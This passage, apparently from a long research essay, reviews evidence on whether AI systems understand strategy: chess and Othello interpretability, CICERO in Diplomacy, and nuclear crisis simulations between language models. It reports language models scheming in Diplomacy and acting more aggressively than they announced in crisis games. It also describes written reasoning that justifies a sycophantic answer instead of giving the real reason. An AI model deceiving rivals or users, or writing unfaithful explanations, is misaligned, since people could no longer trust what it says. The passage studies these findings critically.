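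The foundation doesn't claim that a perfect score proves general intelligence. On the day it published Astra's results, TNW quoted it as "not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation also describes ARC-AGI-3 as a limited test in closed environments, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. In a closed environment, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and players know they have found the goal when the level ends. A government in a crisis, by contrast, may not know for years whether it made the right choice.

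The most important limit of these games as tests of strategic understanding is that they have no opponent. Some contain objects that seem to pursue goals, but those objects follow fixed rules. They don't form beliefs about the player, hide their goals or adapt their plans to the player's habits. KataGo's weakness appeared only when an opponent trained to exploit it, and a game without an opponent can't reveal such a weakness.

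Experimenting is also much safer without an opponent. In ARC-AGI-3, a player can press a key to find out what it does, and can often undo the move. In the invented dispute between Arland and Belmark, Arland could move troops to the border to find out how Belmark reacts. But Belmark would learn something from this too, and might call up its reserves or ask Corland for help. Arland could withdraw its troops, but Belmark would still know they had been there.

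The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says its tasks will require inventing new ideas, not just using known ones. Such tasks are closer to Hassabis's challenge to derive general relativity than to a contest between rivals, so even a perfect score might be weak evidence of how a system handles an opponent.

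## Can understanding be found by looking inside the system?

All the tests so far judge a system by what it does. In 2019, shortly after DeepMind published its paper on AlphaStar, people on the forum LessWrong argued about whether behavior alone can ever be enough to show understanding.

### The dispute over AlphaStar

The forum member orthonormal was impressed that training worked at all in a game as large as StarCraft II, but argued that AlphaStar did no causal reasoning. Orthonormal used the term to mean working out how an opponent could respond to a move and choosing a different move as a result. AlphaStar had a few solid openings for each race and executed them superbly, but it rarely changed its plan in response to what the other player was building.

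The best evidence was where AlphaStar put its buildings. The position of any one building hardly matters, but a badly arranged base can lose a game. In one game, AlphaStar had trapped its new units behind its own factories. The factories can fly, so letting the units out should have been easy. Instead, AlphaStar destroyed one of the factories and started rebuilding it before the units could leave.

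Orthonormal argued that a player like this could reach the top league because the training league did for it what reasoning does for a person. If one version of AlphaStar found a good reply to a plan, the versions that used the plan lost, and training replaced them with versions that did something else. The survivors act as if they had foreseen the reply, but they have no answer to a strategy that no version tried.

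Some of the evidence was weaker than it first looked. Another member checked the recordings and found that the factory game was played by a version of AlphaStar midway through training. A member who had said that AlphaStar never scouted enemy buildings took this back after watching an interview with TLO and a DeepMind researcher. AlphaStar did scout them, but not very well.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the argument itself. AlphaGo Zero's policy plays Go at a professional level without search, including in positions that never came up in training, and Christiano asked how this differs from reasoning. He saw causal reasoning as just another type of computation, which training could eventually find, though perhaps only at great expense and in a much larger network than AlphaStar's. Orthonormal answered that a hand-written search procedure explored possible moves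 for AlphaZero, leaving its network mainly to evaluate positions. Christiano thought search made learning faster and more stable without changing what a network could learn.

Orthonormal accepted that training might, with enormous resources, produce a policy that acts exactly as a reasoning player would. If so, game records cannot settle the dispute, which is about what happens inside the network between receiving a position and choosing a move.

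### Looking ahead without search

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela Chess Zero's policy network with search switched off. The network processes a position in 15 layers. After each layer, it holds 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares.

In one chess puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network has to output only the knight move. If it found that move by looking ahead, its activations should contain some trace of the later rook move, and removing that trace should disrupt its choice of the knight move.

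The researchers tested this with an intervention called *activation patching*:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives the right move.
2. Change one detail of the position, such as removing a piece, so that a different move is best. Run the network on this altered position and save its activations.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the activations for one square with those from the altered position.
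4. Let the network finish, and see how far the probability of the right move has dropped.

The researchers picked alterations that had a large effect on Leela's choice but little effect on a weaker network's, because a simple rule of thumb would probably miss the same details as the weaker network. They also kept only the puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't, about 22,500 of 900,000.

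At layer 10, patching the square of the player's *next* move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the right first move by an average of 1.88. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a drop of 1.88 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive square in each puzzle, excluding that square, the first move's square and the altered square, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 37%.

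They then looked for how this information reaches the first move. Transformers pass information between squares through components called attention heads, and one head in layer 12 often carried it from the later move's square to the first move's square. The network has about 1.5 million such connections, and setting this one to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together had much less effect.

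Finally, they trained a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts a particular fact from the activations. Given the square of the first move, it predicted the square of the player's next move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of Leela with random parameters, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

Another experiment makes it less likely that the network has simply learned to notice dangerous squares, such as h4, without working out any moves. Some heads follow the way a particular piece moves. When the later move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from passing on what a rook would do from its new square, and they did the same with bishops and knights. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

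This is good evidence of short-range planning, at least in difficult tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they followed only one line of play, so they can't say whether it compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz found evidence that the network considers more than one line and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, but that this varies greatly with the position.

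The result supports Christiano's claim that training can put look-ahead into a policy, but it doesn't show that AlphaStar looked ahead. Leela's policy learned by imitating the results of search, which AlphaStar never did, and orthonormal had pointed to that difference. A closer comparison may be a network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban through reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game. Thomas Bush and colleagues reported in 2025 that this network had learned to plan.

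### Finding the answer and playing something else

Even when a network looks ahead correctly, it may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations after each of Leela's layers through the network's output stage, a method called the *logit lens*. This shows which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at that layer.

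In 8,648 hard puzzles, an intermediate layer of the network favoured the right move, but the network's final output was a different move. The network solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same standards of difficulty. Nearly half of the 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles end in checkmate, and some of those needed only one more move by the player after the first.

The look-ahead was working in these puzzles too. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, connection-cutting and probing experiments and got similar though somewhat weaker results. But 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. The last few layers shifted the choice towards safe play, which is usually sensible in chess but was wrong in these puzzles.

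To test this explanation, the researchers pushed the activations at layer 13 in a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved, so caution was still better in some of them. Pushing in random directions helped far less.

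The researchers checked whether the network had been trained to prefer the wrong moves in the forgotten puzzles. They ran the search that produces Leela's training data on those puzzles, and it favoured the right move in 99.4% of them. So the training method would have trained the network towards the right move, but positions like these probably never came up in training.

A network that plays a wrong move may therefore still have found the right one, and researchers may find look-ahead inside a network that plays badly. Strategic understanding, as defined here, has to guide choices. A solution that the network finds and then discards doesn't help it win, though developers may learn from it that the fault is easy to repair.

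### Human ideas in a program that never saw human games

Jenner and colleagues could combine a probe with interventions because they knew which future move to look for. Broader ideas, such as the safety of a king, are harder to test this way. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues relied on probes to find out whether AlphaZero had developed such ideas without seeing any human games.

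The researchers started with formulas that score each position on a human concept. Some came from the handwritten evaluation in an older version of Stockfish, and the researchers wrote 116 more. For each concept, they fitted a weighted sum of AlphaZero's activations to the formula's scores on up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested the fit on other positions. They did this at every layer and at many points in training. They also tried to predict the concepts from the raw position and from an untrained network, to avoid crediting AlphaZero with information that was already easy to read.

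Many of the concepts were hard to read until about 32,000 of the million training steps, and then quickly became much easier. In a separate analysis, the researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the difference in how many of each type of piece the two sides had. By 128,000 steps, the piece values this implied were close to those in chess books.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the authors, compared games between versions from different stages of training before seeing the other results. He thought that the version at 16,000 training steps had a crude idea of what pieces were worth, that the one at 32,000 had a solid idea, and that the main improvement by 64,000 was in judging king safety. His account roughly matches the order in which these concepts began to influence AlphaZero's evaluation.

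But these probes show only that the network contains the information. For example, a probe can read the Stockfish concept "imbalance", which concerns the mix of pieces each side has, from AlphaZero's early layers, but the concept contributes almost nothing to the final evaluation. Cruz found something similar in Leela, where probes could detect the opponent's future moves even when patching gave no conclusive evidence that the network used them.

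McGrath and colleagues also found that a probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. They suggest that this involves some one-step planning, and it may, but a network could also learn what mating threats usually look like without trying out the move.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes like these can find only what people already have a name for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people might not have. They took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with lines that the search had rejected. They then looked for a list of weights v, with as few large entries as possible, such that at every step:

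v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

Here z stands for the activations at that step, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A v that satisfies the inequality measures something the preferred line has more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

The researchers kept a candidate only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, which removed 97.6% of them. They also dropped any candidate they could describe at least as well using activations from human games as from AlphaZero's own games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

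Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. They chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying and in 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. All four improved, but by very different amounts. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

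Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because so few people took part. They also note that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped rule this out. The researchers did make that comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

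The experiment is good evidence that AlphaZero's network holds useful information that top players lack but can learn. It is weaker evidence that the network plans, because the plans came from the search. The network might only recognise that some positions along the way are promising.

An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also reports that strengthening the activations for a known strategic theme led AlphaZero's policy to find more of the right moves in puzzles on that theme. So the network uses some of these ideas, but the test covered themes that people already knew, not the new ones.

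### Does a model that predicts Othello moves know the board?

AlphaZero and Leela receive the board as input, but a language model that reads only a list of moves has to infer where the pieces are. Kenneth Li and colleagues studied this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) using Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and turn over each other's discs. They trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves with no description of the board.

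A probe could nevertheless read the state of the board from the model's activations. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe reported one disc differently, and the model's predictions changed to fit the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg describe a simpler method in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The model records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and adding the right list of numbers to its activations switches a square from one to another.

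*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accepts that experiments like these confirm that the model's record of the board helps cause its predictions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

Others doubt that this amounts to much of a world model. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) objects that the findings don't explain why the record appears, and that the record applies only to the game the model trained on. A more serious objection is that the model may have no general method for updating the board, and may instead rely on many local rules that each work out a few squares in certain situations. A group led by jylin04 came to this view in 2024 after studying the model's internal computations, which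 they described as a "bag of heuristics".

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how far such knowledge carries over. They gave each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained a model further on a few labelled games, and examined the labels it gave to other games. Different lists of moves can lead to the same position. A model that relies on positions should give those lists the same label, and should often give different labels to lists that lead to different positions. The researchers repeated this with many random labellings and scored both tendencies, with 1 as a perfect score.

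| Transformer | Same board, same label | Different boards told apart |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello first | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Not trained on Othello | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Learning Othello didn't help the transformer treat equal boards alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. Four other types of network got better at treating equal boards alike but worse at telling different boards apart. Yet all the models trained on Othello predicted a legal move about 90% of the time.

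A further test suggests that the models had instead recovered "enough of" the board to do their original task. When the researchers trained a model to draw the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one.

The researchers also trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained the model further to predict this force, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In three of the formulas, the force depended on only one mass and not on distance.

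The two sets of Othello results are compatible. Editing the model's internal board changes its choice of legal moves, which is the task it was trained for. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the same knowledge helps with a new task and found that it mostly didn't. Their method has a weakness, since further training changes the network and may damage or bypass existing knowledge. But the method comes closer to testing strategic understanding because it changes the task.

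Neither side has shown that the Othello models plan. Good strategy requires knowing where the discs are, but these experiments concern which moves are legal, not which are good.

### Ranking the evidence

Most chess research doesn't look inside the system. Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 63 studied how a player chooses a move and only 17 studied planning. They didn't count good moves alone as evidence of planning. They separated the quality of a decision from evidence about how the player reached it, and they divided that evidence by whether it came from behaviour or from inside the system. The classification involved a lot of judgement, and no second person independently repeated all of it, so the large gap between the counts matters more than the exact numbers.

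For the claim that a system plans, their distinctions suggest a rough order from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Good moves | AlphaStar's games | Skill in the usual conditions |
| Good moves in new conditions | Replies to new strategies in GENSTRAT | More than a memorised routine |
| A probe finds information | Chess concepts in AlphaZero | Stored information |
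| Changing the information changes the move | Edited boards in Othello-GPT | Stored information that the system uses |
| Disrupting a *future* move changes the present one | Leela's puzzles | Planning, in the positions tested |

A system that keeps playing well after the rules change has shown more strategic understanding than one in which a probe finds the concept of king safety, even if nobody knows how the first system does it. Looking inside a system is most useful when two explanations predict the same moves, as in the dispute over AlphaStar.

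### Why a written explanation may not be the real reason

Reading a language model's reasoning seems to be an easier way to inspect its process, but only five of the 84 groups of studies tested whether an explanation was *faithful*, meaning that it matched how the system actually made its choice. A fluent explanation can be wrong, and even a correct one can be unfaithful, because a good move usually has good reasons whether or not the player thought of them.

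If a model explains a move after choosing it, the explanation can't have caused the choice. The model produces the explanation as it would for someone else's move, by writing what fits the position.

Reasoning written before a move can affect which move the model chooses, because the text becomes part of the model's input as it continues. But the input also includes the position, and the model's activations may favour a move before it has written a word. The reasoning may then only justify that move. Training doesn't necessarily correct this, because developers who reward a model for winning also reward any text that comes before a winning move, whether or not it helped.

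The network may also override an answer without this showing in its output. Sandmann and colleagues point to studies of language models in which the right answer was readable in the middle layers but later layers replaced it, because the prompt contained false examples or because the model tended to agree with the user. A model that switched to the user's opinion might still write a plausible argument for it.

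A tester can check written reasoning much as Jenner and colleagues checked activations. Suppose a model playing chess writes that the enemy knight can't move, and therefore attacks it. The tester changes the sentence to say that the knight is free to move, then lets the model continue. If the model now plays a different move, the sentence probably affected its choice. If it still attacks the knight, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the sentence or may have detected from the board position that it was false.

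Written reasoning is more likely to be faithful when the problem is too long for the network to solve without writing down intermediate results. Mistakes are also evidence that the reasoning is faithful when the model acts on them, as Gemini did after miscalculating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A correct calculation followed by a good move would have been weaker evidence, because the model could have made the same move without the calculation.

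## Do Diplomacy and simulated crises test geopolitical understanding?

Geopolitics is an appealing test of general intelligence partly because governments in a crisis must decide whether to believe others, which the chess and Othello networks never had to do. Researchers can't rerun a real crisis, so they use the board game Diplomacy and invented crises in which language models play the leaders.

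### How CICERO plays Diplomacy

Diplomacy is set in Europe just before the First World War. Seven players each command one power's armies and fleets, and a player who controls more than half of the supply centers on the map wins. Before each move, the players negotiate in private, two at a time. They then choose their orders simultaneously, and no rule makes them keep the promises they made. A unit can support another player's unit, and because the powers start out fairly equal, players usually need allies to get ahead.

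Self-play is less reliable in Diplomacy than in chess because copies of a program can settle on habits that human allies don't share. One self-play program was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people, even without any talking.

Meta's CICERO (2022) therefore learned from people as well. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it joins a planning module to a language model trained on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. During a negotiation, CICERO works like this:

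1. The planning module predicts what every player will do, based on the board and the conversations so far.
2. It picks a good move for CICERO, and a move it would like its partner to make, from among those the partner might plausibly choose.
3. The language model writes a message that fits this pair of moves. If CICERO plans to enter Bulgaria with its partner's help, the message might ask for support there.
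4. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much to an enemy.

The module plans again whenever CICERO sends or receives a message. In simplified form, it predicts a player's moves with this rule:

probability of move a ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is how likely a person would be to make the move after that conversation, Q(a) is what the move is worth to the player, and λ sets how much human habit counts. Suppose an ally promises to stay out of a province, and people who write such a message keep their word 80% of the time. If attacking and staying out are worth the same, CICERO puts the probability that the ally stays out at 80%. If attacking is worth 2λ more, its weight rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × e², or about 1.48, against 0.8 for staying out, and the probability of an attack becomes 65%.

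So CICERO evaluates another player's promise by what people usually do after such a conversation and whether the player would gain by breaking it, without trying to detect lies. That is a sensible way to treat a promise between states, but CICERO's designers wrote the procedure, and it works only for Diplomacy. Chollet's argument about Deep Blue implies that some of the credit belongs to the designers.

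### Five minutes to negotiate

CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. An equal split among seven players would give each 14.3%. CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

Each negotiation period lasted five minutes, in which a person might have to follow six conversations, type replies and work out orders for every unit. CICERO sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, and it didn't have to type. Its speed may therefore have helped, but we can't tell from the results how much. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure kept people from noticing its mistakes, and they expect longer negotiations to be harder for it. Giving the same players a day for each turn would test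 both possibilities.

### Persuasion or calculation?

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked whether CICERO wins by talking or by choosing better moves. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each and CICERO in the remaining seats. Turns lasted ten minutes, and the people knew that a program was playing.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. Comparing CICERO with people who played the same power is more informative. As Austria, CICERO finished with an average of 7.9 supply centers and people with 1.0. As Italy, which has to coordinate armies and fleets carefully, CICERO averaged 4.1 and people 3.9.

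The researchers also had CICERO play 180 games against itself. In each game, three copies could communicate and four could not. Depending on the game, the three exchanged ordinary messages, messages only about moves, or random messages from old games. Messages about moves helped most, but they gained the three copies only 0.2 supply centers more than random messages did (plausible range −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 supply centers. Talking to copies of itself did little for CICERO, but people might respond differently.

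To measure persuasion in the games with people, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded what each player planned before the talks. They counted a suggestion as successful if the player who received it hadn't planned that move but then made it. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while CICERO succeeded in 10.9%.

CICERO's arguments may have been worse, but people may also have distrusted it because it was a machine. By the end of a game, people could usually tell which players were CICERO. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people, although the researchers' software found that CICERO broke its commitments less often than people did. The software was unreliable, however, and only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real. A better test of CICERO's arguments would hide who wrote each message.

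CICERO also sent about 205 messages per seat, compared with about 107 for people, so it made more attempts to persuade per game. This partly makes up for its lower success rate, but the evidence suggests that it won mainly because it made better moves. Choosing those moves involved predicting what people would do, partly from their messages, so CICERO was doing more than assessing military strength. But Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it considered only a message's effect on the current turn's moves, not on the relationship later in the game. Ignoring those later effects would be a serious weakness in a real diplomat.

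### General language models at the table

CICERO was built for Diplomacy, but the harness in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) lets any language model play the full game, including the negotiations, without special training. Larger models did best, but smaller ones played adequately. Their play is evidence of broader ability than CICERO's, though they may have read about the game, including its standard plans. Players have names for these plans, and CICERO recommended one called the "lepanto" to an ally.

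A program can play Diplomacy well without negotiating. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned for the version of the game without negotiation. The model's average score was 23.0% against a pool of programs that included CICERO with its search switched off. This is a good result against strong opponents, but it can't show whether the model can judge when to trust an ally.

Scores in Diplomacy also depend on a model's goals. According to ChinaTalk's *$25k Contest*, the company Good Start Labs found that Claude often chose peace over victory, while some other models schemed and attacked without being asked to. A model that settles for a draw may still understand the position well. In simulated nuclear crises, however, another version of Claude was one of the most aggressive players.

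### Nuclear crises between language models

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of simulated nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated early. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and took little account of differences between opponents, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed. Those models are now long out of date.

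That summary of Lamparth's experiment comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne, who also worked on the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, wanted longer crises in which players could build a reputation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

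Every turn has three phases. The model first assesses the situation and its rival, then forecasts the rival's next action. Finally, it announces an intention, called a signal, and chooses its real action, which can differ from the signal. Both sides act simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that range from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. The models see only descriptions of the options, but the software gives each one a number from −95 to 1,000. Nuclear-level actions carry a 5–15% risk of an accident that pushes the action up by one to three steps, and the rival isn't told it was an accident.

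| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, deadline | Action within 50 points of signal | Forecast within 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 50% | 51% |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in the games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it escalated much further and usually won. Payne thinks its training discouraged escalation, and that the prospect of certain defeat overrode this.

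The deadline may not be the cause, though, because the games with deadlines also had different stories from the games without them. In one, survival "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another the leaders face the destruction of their regime. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running each story with and without a deadline would separate them, but would need more games, since some of the comparisons use only three.

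### Were the models bluffing?

Payne argues that the models deceived each other without being told to. The best evidence is a pattern in Claude's behavior that random inconsistency wouldn't produce. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but at middle levels, between 200 and 500 points, they were more aggressive than its signals 70% of the time.

A gap between signal and action can also come from an accident. In Payne's most dramatic example, GPT-5.2 repeatedly threatened more than it carried out, and Gemini learned to dismiss its threats. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced and chose a nuclear campaign (725), but an accident turned it into all-out war (1,000). Payne lists this turn as a signal of 725 and an action of 1,000. If Payne's totals count accidents in the same way, they exaggerate how often models meant to exceed their signals.

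It is also unclear whether a signal could deceive the rival. The paper describes signals in one place as a way to communicate within a turn, but elsewhere says that the rival sees them only on the next turn, alongside the real action. If the second description is right, a false signal can't mislead the rival about the move it announces, although it can still affect the sender's reputation.

The private explanations are also hard to interpret. Payne presents several remarks about the value of seeming unpredictable as examples of Gemini's "madman" strategy. But the instructions describe one of the two leaders as unpredictable and cunning, and one of the quoted remarks comes from Claude playing that leader, so at least some of this language probably came from the role.

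### Why nobody backed down

In 95% of the games, at least one side took an action ranked at or above a tactical nuclear strike. Threats to destroy cities count, because they rank higher than a limited strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice by accident. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming.

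The scoring makes this less puzzling. Each turn, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead wins the game. A side that concedes therefore nearly always loses territory. Even a model that hadn't been told this rule could see the territory change after each turn. Escalation also damages both sides' forces, but not enough to stop it from winning games.

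The models may therefore have understood the game quite well. That doesn't show how they would advise a real government, whose leaders would lose far more than points if cities were destroyed. Payne had no human players, so the results also can't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been under the same rules. A version in which any nuclear use left both sides worse off would test whether the models change their strategy when escalation no longer benefits them.

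### Four hundred dilemmas without a right answer

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that uses short questions instead of long games. Experts wrote 400 multiple-choice scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The scenarios first referred to "Actor A" and "Actor B", and replacing these with the names of real countries produced 66,473 questions.

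In CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, models differed widely in how often they recommended force. When there were only two choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended it about 17% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 45%. Models also tended to recommend less escalation when advising China and Russia than when advising the United States and Britain.

These are old models, and the 2026 version of the benchmark still tests that generation. A newer study of nuclear decisions compared seven American and Chinese models. Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan report the results in CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, published shortly before the two leaders met in May 2026. DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10% of crisis scenarios, and DeepSeek and Qwen each recommended threatening to use them about 20% of the time.

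None of these percentages measures understanding. Jensen and colleagues say that their questions have no objectively correct answers and that they are measuring preferences. A model that always recommends restraint would look safe even if its answers had nothing to do with the scenario. The differences between countries may reflect bias, but countries also differ in their armies, allies and nuclear weapons, so good advice for one may be bad for another.

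### Telling insight from recital

Simulated crises have no answer key, and good arguments alone don't show that a model understands the crisis. The models in Payne's simulation discussed credibility, windows of opportunity and the dangers of escalation much as strategists do. But models are trained on a great deal of writing about strategy, including the work of Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, the Cold War theorists whose ideas shaped the simulation. An apt remark about credibility might come from analysing the crisis or from recalling how people write about crises.

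Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same instructions, and that each kept its style whichever country it led. If Cold War cues had determined their behavior, he would expect the models to all manage crises carefully. This is good evidence that the cues didn't determine every move. But the models could still have been reciting the literature, since it contains arguments for threats as well as restraint, and different models could have picked up different parts of it.

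Prompt wording is another problem. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which rephrasing a prompt without changing its meaning led models to recommend different actions in wargames. If a model's advice changes when only the wording does, something other than its understanding of the situation is affecting that advice.

A model's choices in a simulated crisis can be partly checked against history. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' moves in a simulated dispute over Greenland with what governments did in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. A match would show that the models behave somewhat like governments, but it wouldn't prove that they understand geopolitics, because governments make mistakes and a model may be recalling what they did from its training data.

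Payne's simulation includes a better test of understanding. Nobody knows the best move in his crises, but each model forecast its rival's move before choosing its own, so the forecasts can be checked against what the rival did. A model that consistently forecasts well has learned something about its rival, regardless of how it writes about deterrence. On average, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

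Those errors are hard to judge without a simple rule for comparison. Payne counts a forecast within 50 points as exact, but everything from returning to the starting line (0) to all-out conventional war (100) lies within 50 points of "limited military probing" (50). Someone who forecast limited probing every turn would be "exact" whenever the rival avoided nuclear-level actions. A tester could measure the improvement over a simple rule, such as expecting the rival to repeat its last move:

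improvement = 1 − (model's average error / simple rule's average error)

If the simple rule missed by 140 points, Claude's miss of 85 would be 39% smaller. If the rule missed by 80, Claude would have done slightly worse.

Forecasts are most revealing when the rival has a reason to change its behavior. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. It wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's earlier restraint, but it still expected that restraint to continue and forecast only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy cities and won.

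A tester can create such moments deliberately. Suppose the original crisis involves two real states and resembles a famous one that ended with the aggressor withdrawing. A second version calls them Arland and Belmark and removes recognisable details, but keeps the facts about their armies, allies and interests. A third rephrases the original. In the first three, Arland's leader faces an election next month and voters oppose a war, which is a strong reason to withdraw. In a fourth, the election is a year away. People play Arland 100 times in each version, and two models forecast whether it will withdraw. The numbers are invented:

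| Version | Arland withdraws | Oak's forecast | Pine's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 times in 100 | 70% | 70% |
| States renamed | 69 | 68% | 45% |
| Same facts, new wording | 71 | 71% | 55% |
| Election a year away | 25 | 30% | 69% |

Oak and Pine look equally good on the original. But Oak's forecasts change with Arland's interests, while Pine's forecast stays the same when those interests change and shifts when only the names or wording change. Pine was probably relying on the famous crisis.

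Tests need to disguise real states and leaders more thoroughly than Payne's simulation did. Its states have invented names, but one leader is a young, Harvard-educated president and the other a dramatic party leader of humble origins, so a model could easily recognise Kennedy and Khrushchev. Researchers have also begun to alter the situation itself. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) varies the number of powers, how long the players expect to keep dealing with each other, and whether they can communicate.

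The choice of rival also matters. A language model may forecast another model well by working out what it would do itself, since both learned from similar text. This approach wouldn't help much against a government with different fears and habits. CICERO's record is stronger evidence because the system had to predict people, though only on a small map with exact rules.

Finally, a good forecast is useful only if it affects the model's choice. Payne's software passes each forecast to the model before the model chooses an action, so a tester could edit the forecast and see whether the action changes, just as a tester could edit a chess model's written reasoning.

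## Does forecasting world events test geopolitical understanding?

Unlike decisions in a simulated crisis, forecasts of real events can be checked against what happens. In a forecasting tournament, people and AI systems give probabilities for questions such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September. Their forecasts are scored a few months later, when the outcomes are known. The best AI systems now do about as well as the best people. But a system can score well without knowing much about why states fight, so judging its geopolitical understanding also requires knowing how it achieved its score.

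### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

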